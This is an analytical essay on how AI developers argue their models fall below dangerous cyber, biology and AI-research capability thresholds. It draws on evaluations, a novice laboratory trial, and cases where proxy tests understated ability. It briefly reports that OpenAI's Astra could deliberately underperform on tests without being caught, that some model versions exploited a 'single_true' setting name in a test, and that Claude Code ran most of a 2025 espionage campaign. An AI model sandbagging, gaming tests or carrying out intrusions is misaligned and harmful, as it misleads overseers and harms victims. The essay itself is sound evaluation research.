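OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second version of the test, with 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results made memory a much less likely explanation, though the test still covered only one piece of software.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on widely used software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common security tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a browser, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and 12 hours later it worked on the public release. In a separate experiment, Astra took less than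 12 hours to gain full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company still had to generalise from the attacks it had described, which were on one browser and one operating system, because the threshold refers to "many" systems. But it had much less need to argue from a proxy, since Astra had done most of the threat task itself, leaving out only the attack on a victim.

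### Would harder tests help?

The 2024 Planned Obsolescence essay argues that people should agree in advance on a test hard enough that a pass would justify strong safeguards, even though these are expensive and get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI's experiments with the browser and operating system are close to the kind of test the essay proposes, but for hacking instead of biology.

The objection is that a capable model may fail a very hard test. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had used the Elite challenges as its rule-out test, it might have concluded that Astra was below the Critical threshold.

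Seven failures is also a small sample. Even if the seven challenges were equally difficult, a model that could solve such challenges a third of the time would fail all seven about 6 percent of the time. The test conditions may also have mattered, since Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI let Astra search the web and direct up to 64 other agents. The two companies may also disagree about how well protected a target must be to count as hardened.

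In biology, OpenAI does rely on failures on difficult tests. Astra would be Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or could complete the whole engineering process without a person. To judge this, OpenAI uses four harmless prediction tasks, all based on laboratory data:

| What the model predicts | Score that suggests Critical capability | Astra's best score |
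|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of AAV, a harmless virus, package DNA | 0.60 or more | 0.53 |
| How small changes affect the human protein SHP2 | 0.60 or more | 0.40 |
| How well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 or more | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses that infect bacteria evolve | 9.40 or less | 12.58 |

The four scores are on different scales, and on the last one lower is better. For the tasks other than AAV, OpenAI used internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to decide what score would be worrying. It calls those thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set.

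OpenAI argues that predicting the effects of changes to SHP2 is a narrower problem than designing something new, so a model that predicts them badly may have limited ability to design. This version of the necessity premise is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI says accurate predictions would reduce trial and error, which suggests that an expert without them could sometimes run more experiments instead. The expert might also use specialised biology software for the predictions and Astra for something else. OpenAI's list of bottlenecks includes design, but also coming up with ideas, laboratory work, practical organisation and laboratory automation. All four tests are about design, so they support the inability claim only if an attacker can't get past the design bottleneck another way.

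Astra scored 0.528 on the AAV task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, even though Astra is much more capable in other areas. Balesni and colleagues recommend investigating when a stronger model doesn't score higher. The skill may not depend much on general ability. But OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. That makes a low score harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that Astra held back on the biology tasks.

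OpenAI also retired two older biology tests, even though Astra had failed both and keeping them would have made the inability claim look stronger. In one, models had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target without being told how many would. Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that only one protein would bind because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". The other test compared the model's DNA designs with those of an existing program, but a separate program scored the designs, so a model could improve its score by learning the scoring program's mistakes.

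### Anthropic's second threshold

Anthropic now has two thresholds for help with making chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it did the same for Opus 5.5 in September.

These decisions were becoming harder. In June, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

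The claim that Opus 5.5 lacks the dangerous capability depends on weaknesses that remained after the model did well elsewhere. Anthropic found it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with no improvement on several weaknesses that the company considered "disqualifying" in the earlier model. These weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. The argument is reasonable for attackers who lack such experts, but less convincing for a team that already has one and wants the model to do everything else.

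Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, a blogger who regularly reviews system cards, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to write reports on difficult scientific problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare-earth elements.

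The model clearly helped participants. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without it, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic said the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

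The low feasibility scores are the best evidence in these results that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but the exercise had obstacles that a real attacker might not face. The teams had sixteen hours, which is very short for such a project. They also had significant trouble with the software and tools, which Anthropic says was not necessarily due to the model's abilities. With more time and working tools, they might have written more feasible reports. If every report scores between 0 and 3, the scale may also have a floor effect that hides improvement between models, even as the estimated work they save nearly doubles.

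thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have put it above. He also doubts that the exercise would give advance warning of a model that overcomes these weaknesses.

The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to be about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing its specialists could have crossed the old threshold and still be below the new one, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification and not a change of substance. It may therefore be easier than before to defend a claim that a model is below CB-2 with the same evidence.

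### Automating AI research

Developers also make inability claims about AI research, because a model that greatly speeds up the development of its successors could bring other dangers sooner. OpenAI placed Astra below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78 percent on a test made from 41 real faults in the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. This was below the score OpenAI would treat as a sign of High capability.

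Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at improving the training of a small language model. OpenAI points out that this does not show Astra can run the largest training projects. That limit is a good reason not to treat the result as proof of danger, but it isn't evidence that Astra lacks the ability. Evidence of inability has to come from what Astra failed to do, such as fixing the remaining faults.

Anthropic has often argued that a model is below a capability threshold by comparing it with another model. In June 2026, it said that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is sensible if the tests are sound and Mythos 5 is below the threshold, but if Anthropic is wrong about Mythos 5, it may be wrong about Sonnet 5 too. The argument also works only when the new model is weaker than the one it is compared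 with. By September, Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 as equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research, so it needed other evidence.

Its two further reasons were that Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development over a sustained period. External tests were consistent with this. Measuring the pace of a company's work avoids the problem of models scoring near the maximum on fixed test questions, but it is hard to know how fast the work would have gone without AI.

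thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 is also below this threshold. A few days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. The estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. An estimate of 1.9 with a range that extends to 3 can't show that the true figure is below 2, and it can't show that the figure is above 2 either. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 for help with biological weapons in 2025, it treated a result that close as a reason for stronger safeguards.

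## Do biology test scores predict what novices can do in a laboratory?

Anthropic and OpenAI treat high biology scores as a reason for precaution and low ones as reassurance. In doing so, they assume that a model's score is evidence of what people could achieve in a laboratory with its help. In 2025, researchers began to test this assumption on a large scale by giving novices the leading models of the time and measuring what the novices could do.

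SecureBio sorts the evidence about AI and biological weapons into four tiers. The lowest is theoretical arguments, such as those based on the difficulties of past weapons programmes. Computer-based evaluations come next, ranging from multiple-choice exams to tasks in which an agent redesigns a pathogen's genome. The third tier is trials in which people do real laboratory work with and without AI, and the highest is actual attacks or near misses. Even an attack might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without AI. This would be especially hard to prove if the first attackers were people who could almost have succeeded without it, as SecureBio expects.

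SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies of a new drug, which are cheaper than clinical trials and more informative than theory. But there is little to check the evaluations against. SecureBio judges that only one laboratory trial of AI assistance has been large enough to count as proper evidence.

### Novices on written tasks

Early trials with human participants mostly used written tasks. In trials that OpenAI and the American research organisation RAND published in 2024, people planned protocols or looked for information but did no laboratory work.

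Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also tested novices only on computer tasks, but much harder ones. Participants worked on eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could switch between several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others had the internet, with AI search summaries turned off. Zhang and colleagues estimate that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

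*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, reports that novices' accuracy was 5 percent without AI models and 17 percent with them. That is a ratio of 3.4, so the figure of 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division. If the percentages are right, novices with AI models still got about five in six questions wrong.

The study had few participants. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months. They alternated between working with models and without them, so Zhang and colleagues could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the long coding tasks, usually one each. Some people in each group had experience testing models or writing prompts, which most novices lack.

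Novices using AI models beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four question sets with an expert baseline. But the experts got 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues say the novices had ample time, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from working longer.

The models often did better by themselves than the novices did with them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with models scored 28 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. o3 alone had scored 44 percent, so a participant who copied its answers would probably have done better. This makes a low score for a model alone somewhat more reassuring about novices, because the usual worry is that a person might get more out of the model than the test does. Such a score is little evidence about what experts could do with the model, since they are better able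 to recognise a wrong answer.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the only trial that SecureBio considers large enough. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About half came from biological fields. Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

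An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off. Hong and colleagues chose them for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and tests of DNA cloning. All participants first had four hours of training in how to use such models.

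The five tasks represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells growing, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

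Only four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this result alone, the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the comparison.

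Many more people managed to keep the cells growing, so that task is more informative. Of the people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly on any of the other tasks.

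After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but it remains uncertain because both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect.

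Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anybody who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, and the same people worked on several tasks. A separate analysis of how far each person got gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent that models helped, depending on the task.

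### Comparing the two studies

Zhang and colleagues' interval for written tasks starts at 2.63, just above the 2.62 at which Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task ends. Both studies used models from the same period, including some of the same ones, so together they seem to show that AI helps novices much more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

Part of the gap comes from comparing ratios. If 55.3 percent of people can already keep cells growing, a model can make success at most 1.8 times as likely, while a group that starts at 5 percent accuracy could improve twentyfold. The gains are similar in percentage points: models added about 12 to accuracy on the written tasks, if the blog's figures are right, and 13.5 to success with the cells. But far fewer people managed to join the DNA or produce the virus, and models made no clear difference on those tasks even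 though there was plenty of room to improve.

In the trial, novices who could consult o3 completed the core sequence no more often than novices who couldn't, even though o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This gives developers a reason to doubt that a model with a high score will greatly improve what novices can do in a laboratory.

The trial provides less evidence about low scores, because every model in it was among the strongest then available. To test whether low-scoring models help less, researchers would need a third group using an older, weaker model. If that group did as well as the group with strong models, a low score would not be evidence that a model can't help. The trial's result could also have several causes, and each would change what a test score means.

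### Hands-on skill

Perhaps the models' advice was good enough but the participants lacked the skill to follow it. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists, like plumbers and surgeons, learn by failing repeatedly while somebody experienced supervises them. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on the angle of the tip, the speed of the hand and the thickness of the liquid, and some students need more than 50 attempts to get it right. The trial offers some support for this. So few participants passed the pipetting task at first that the organisers introduced an easier standard on the second day to let them move on.

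Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their SecureBio co-authors estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
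| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers for novices, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people have. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete in iGEM each year. Most of those students had teachers, though, so these numbers don't measure how easily someone could acquire the skills alone.

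The trial is better evidence on that point, because nobody taught the participants any laboratory technique. More than half of the group without AI models kept their cells growing, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Anybody may therefore be able to learn some of what Olvera describes as knowledge in the hands by watching a video and practising for a few weeks.

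Working out why an experiment failed is harder to learn that way. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by Hindustan Times, says it is not enough to put genetic material into cells and hope for a virus. Current models can offer only limited help with troubleshooting, if their low scores on LabBench are a guide. LabBench, by Reilly and colleagues, tests how well models choose the next experiment.

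If hands-on skill was the main obstacle, novices would probably fail whether their model scored low or high. The developer could still make an inability claim about novices, but the low score would add little support. For users who already have the skill, the trial gives no reason to discount a high score. A laboratory technician who lacks only the specialist knowledge might gain far more from a strong model than these volunteers did.

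Machines could also replace some of the skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), one of the eight task sets that Zhang and colleagues used, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The instructions often contained coding errors, which the model corrected once it saw the error messages. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The model had succeeded less often in simulation, probably because it didn't always check its work. These were only three runs of a routine procedure, and an attacker would need a robot, but a developer can't assume that every user will have to do all the work by hand.

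### Wrong advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., November 2026), a reanalysis of the trial by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, suggests a different explanation. It looks at the task of joining pieces of DNA. Before starting lab work, participants had to decide which of 17 pieces to combine and by what method. That decision requires no manual skill, and a model that sees the sequences could in principle make it.

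The original analysis suggested that this step had gone well. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, it counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Since only 12 of them produced the correct DNA, it looked as though most had failed at the bench. But many participants had asked for several pieces, and the right ones were only some of these. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt:

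| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a correct combination of pieces | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 |

So 31 of the 60 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded, compared with the 21 percent that the earlier count implies. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 percent as an upper limit, because the other 31 might have made practical mistakes even with the right plan. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in general.

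Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The transcripts support his account. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task, although they gave usable instructions for growing cells.

With good advice, all 60 people might have used a workable plan. If 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have produced the correct DNA instead of 12. In the trial, a third of those who got this far completed the core sequence. At that rate, about eight people with models would have completed it, or 11 percent, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, so the models would have made success about 1.6 times as likely. This calculation is optimistic, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so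 practical skill remains an important obstacle even under the reanalysis.

If wrong advice was the main obstacle, test scores should help predict what novices can do, as long as the test covers the decisions they get wrong. A novice relying on a model that consistently chooses the wrong pieces of DNA will fail at this task unless they find the answer elsewhere. A model that chooses correctly could help much more than the models in the trial did.

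However, Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on cloning tests, and the models still gave bad advice about cloning. Even a high score on a closely related test did not guarantee that a novice would get the right answer.

### Poor use of the models

A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, in the terms an expert would use. A novice may leave out the DNA sequence, describe a problem vaguely or fail to notice that an answer makes no sense. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written requests than 2026 models are. The same model could therefore answer correctly in a test but give a novice the wrong answer, and it is hard to tell whether the model or the novice's question was at fault.

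Participants' use of the models ranged from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although they could have shown the model their cells in a photograph. Over time, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that more use simply leads to better results. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would make the comparison understate any benefit. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some novices to several weeks of training with models and others to the usual four hours.

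If the main obstacle was that novices used the model poorly, a low score is still reassuring when the evaluators worked hard to get good answers, because novices would probably get worse ones. If the evaluators asked the questions carelessly, a practised attacker might get more from the model than they did. For a high-scoring model, the trial would underestimate what a practised attacker could achieve. Its result could also become outdated as people get more familiar with AI, even if the model doesn't change.

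### Too few successes

Finally, the models may have helped with the core sequence even though the trial couldn't show it. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. In a companion study, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Only about 6 percent of participants succeeded, which left too few successes to compare.

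Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17 percent. If a model nearly doubled the number of novices who completed the sequence, the trial would therefore have missed the effect almost two times in three. The same is true of the 1.6-fold improvement that better advice might have produced.

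Suppose a developer thought, before the trial, that there was a 20 percent chance that models would double novices' odds of success and an 80 percent chance that they would have no effect. A non-significant result would lower the 20 percent only to about 14 percent. If the developer had instead feared that models would triple the odds, the same result would lower it to about 7 percent. The actual result is slightly stronger evidence against a large effect than non-significance alone, because the group with models did a little worse than the group without them.

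Researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from such a low starting point. A longer trial or easier tasks would also help by allowing more people to succeed.

Low statistical power is no reason to think biology scores are good or bad predictors. A developer with a low-scoring model would have to rely on the score and on expert judgement about what it means. If the model scored high, the developer could not dismiss the score by arguing that similar models had failed to help novices, because those models may have helped considerably.

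Low statistical power can't be the whole explanation, because Rodriguez and colleagues found specific mistakes in the participants' work. Wrong advice can't be either, because more than half of the participants with a workable plan still failed. The most plausible reading is that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help with laboratory work, but that bad plans and inexperience kept most of them from finishing.

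### What about newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The Active Site trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year, according to somebody who helped to set it up (METR, 2026). The main obstacle to running more such trials is finding people who can organise them well, not the cost. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the 2025 trial ended, and developers had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results.

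More evidence from written work appeared in December 2025. According to Hindustan Times, AISI reported that the leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with a difficult stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. These findings make it less likely that a novice would start with a bad plan, but they don't show whether the novice could do the laboratory work.

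SecureBio proposes to fill the gap with what it calls "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists measure immune responses that predict whether a vaccine will protect people. Researchers would first use the records of a laboratory trial to find out which steps models had helped participants with and which they had not. They would then find or write test questions about those steps, and check whether differences between models' scores on the questions matched differences in how much the models helped people. If the differences matched, evaluators could use the questions to estimate the uplift from each new model without repeating the trial.

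Rodriguez and colleagues have carried out part of this programme. They found that 2026 models no longer make some consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and concluded that future trials could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it assumes that correcting those mistakes would lead to more success in the laboratory. Researchers can't yet check whether models that score higher also help people more, because there has been only one large trial, of one generation of models.

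Scores also depend on which questions a test includes. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent progress is concentrated in the difficult ones. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests the planning of DNA cloning, the part of the work where many participants went wrong. But each model gets a single, well-defined request, and cannot ask what materials are available or revise its plan after an experiment fails. The simulator that checks the plans reports only the first error that would stop the work, so the result doesn't show whether the later steps would have succeeded. *BenchBench-Cloning* says that it doesn't measure results in the laboratory, and suggests carrying out the models' plans in future versions.

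Until there is another trial, the 2025 results are most useful to developers of weaker models. If a new model scores below the mid-2025 models on a broad range of tests, including tests of the steps where participants went wrong, its developer can argue that it would probably help novices no more than those models did. The upper end of the estimate for a typical task is still a 2.6-fold improvement, so the developer would also have to show that this much help is acceptable. The developer of a model that scores well above the mid-2025 models can't make that argument, because the model may give good advice at the steps where the older ones failed, and the trial sets no upper limit on how much that would help.

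## When have proxy evaluations understated what a system could do?

In some known cases in computer security, models did badly on a test, and later evidence showed that they, or people using them, could do more than the scores implied. The error can go the other way in biology, where a high score may exaggerate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

A proxy evaluation understates an ability when evaluators conclude from a low score that a system can't do something it could do at the time. Showing this requires later evidence about the same model. For example, Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company network, where Claude Opus 4.6 had failed with the same token budget. Mythos Preview was a better model, so its success did not prove AISI wrong about Opus 4.6.

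### Meta's exploitation tests

In April 2024, Meta researchers published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests that included finding and exploiting software flaws. They generated small programs at random so that no model could have seen them during training. Each program contained a flaw, and the model had to write an input that exploited it. In the buffer overflow tests, an input too long for the memory set aside for it spills over and changes a neighbouring value. A model got half marks for changing the value and full marks for changing it to a number in the right range.

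Most models scored zero on these tests. Most also scored zero on tests of SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, although GPT-4 scored 20 percent. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely, in their present state, to disrupt attack and defence in this area.

Two months later, two members of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown software flaws, replied that Meta's format made the tasks unrealistically difficult (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). The model received the whole program at once and had to give only the answer. It couldn't write out its reasoning, do a calculation on a computer or run the program to see what happened. Human experts, by contrast, form a guess, test it and try again.

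Glazunov and Brand's own system, Naptime, let a model do the same. It provided tools for browsing the code, running short calculations and watching the program as it ran. Each attempt could have up to 16 steps, and the system checked automatically whether the attempt had succeeded. They ran Meta's buffer overflow tests on four models, in the original format and with Naptime:

| Model | Original format, 1 attempt | Original format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
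|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The comparison holds the model and the tasks fixed, so it shows that the original scores far understated what GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro could do. More attempts alone would not have revealed this, because even 20 attempts in the original format produced only solutions worth half marks, which a model could earn by guessing the length of the input.

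The original format also had a floor effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.01 and 0.02 in it, but 0.04 and 0.71 with Naptime and a single attempt. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from such tools, because it has to combine several of them without making a mistake. They tested only models they expected to use tools well, and left out Mistral's models because they could not get the system to work reliably with them. The large gains therefore don't show that every low-scoring model had an ability that the original format missed.

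On a second group of tests, called "advanced memory corruption", GPT-4 Turbo had to make a program crash. Its score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, a gain that can be roughly divided among three changes. Software that detected memory errors more consistently raised the score to 0.32, so half of the model's successes had probably gone unnoticed in the original test. Allowing 20 attempts raised it to 0.42, and Naptime accounted for the rest.

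Some of the test programs also contained an unintended and much easier way to cause a crash, which inflated scores. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 in the original format and 0.55 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Meta's format still understated the model's ability considerably, but by less than the first comparison had suggested.

An inability claim based on a proxy assumes that the model can't pass the proxy, but GPT-4 Turbo could. Bhatt and colleagues' conclusion may still have been true. Glazunov and Brand agreed that substantial progress was necessary before such tools could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta's tests always contain a flaw, and the model always knows where to send its input, whereas a researcher facing a large program spends much of the time working out where to look.

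Bhatt and colleagues had also written that a model able to solve their tests reliably would be a significant breakthrough in exploiting flaws. Within two months, GPT-4 Turbo was reliably solving the buffer overflow tests, but the people who got it to do this did not think it was much use to them yet. Failing the tests in their original format was weak evidence that a model lacked the dangerous capability, and passing them with tools was weak evidence that it had it.

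### A flaw in real software

Google Project Zero (2024) reports that Big Sleep, Naptime's successor, built with Google DeepMind, found a previously unknown and probably exploitable memory flaw outside the benchmark, in the widely used database program SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software.

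Big Sleep ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on the buffer overflow tests in Meta's format. It may have used a newer version than the one tested, so this comparison is slightly weaker than the one between the two formats. Still, anyone who had taken the 0.01 as evidence that the model could not find a real memory flaw would have been proved wrong within months.

The agent had help from people. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for problems related to each remaining change. This gave it a starting point, although the flaw it found was only loosely related to the change it had been given. The copy of SQLite it tested also had built-in checks switched on, one of which stopped the program when the flaw occurred.

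SQLite's code is public, so an attacker could have arranged all of this. A fair test of what Gemini 1.5 Pro could do for an attacker would therefore have included the same help.

One success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, and the agent only made the program crash, which is well short of a working attack. The Big Sleep team called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer (a program that feeds software many altered inputs) designed for the particular target would probably be at least as effective. An existing fuzzer did not find this flaw in 150 hours of processor time.

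### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them.

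Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, which included exploring networks, finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The company has not named the model. TakeOverBench, a website that compares models' test results, lists Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as released in May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. The attackers therefore probably used one of the first three, although they could have used an older one.

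Anthropic had tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on capture-the-flag challenges before their release. A model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 30 attempts:

| Type of challenge | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Insecure software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Working out what a compiled program does | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
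| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

From these and other results, Anthropic concluded that the models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities" in computer security. It had no formal threshold in this field and said it would keep assessing the risk. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.1, according to the company's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges from the public Cybench set, compared with 16 for Opus 4, an improvement Anthropic described as incremental.

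Unlike Meta's format, these tests gave the models a good chance to succeed. The models had a code editor, several terminal sessions, standard security tools and plenty of attempts, and Anthropic saw no sign that refusals had lowered their scores. Opus 4 was also the first Claude model to complete one of the network challenges without special assistance, which was a warning sign. Nothing in the campaign shows that Opus 4 should have scored higher on these tests.

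The weak point was the link between the scores and the harm. Among other dangers, Anthropic had listed in the system card that a model would let elite attackers run many operations in parallel, perhaps with the help of expert-designed software. The campaign looks much like that. But a capture-the-flag score measures whether a model can solve a problem, not how many targets one person can attack with its help.

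In an example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours on breaking into a network while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. An operator who spent ten minutes on each hour of Claude's work could supervise six such intrusions at once. This kind of uplift wouldn't count under the template by Goemans and colleagues, which measures whether attackers move up a tier of skill. A state-sponsored group may already have had all the necessary skill.

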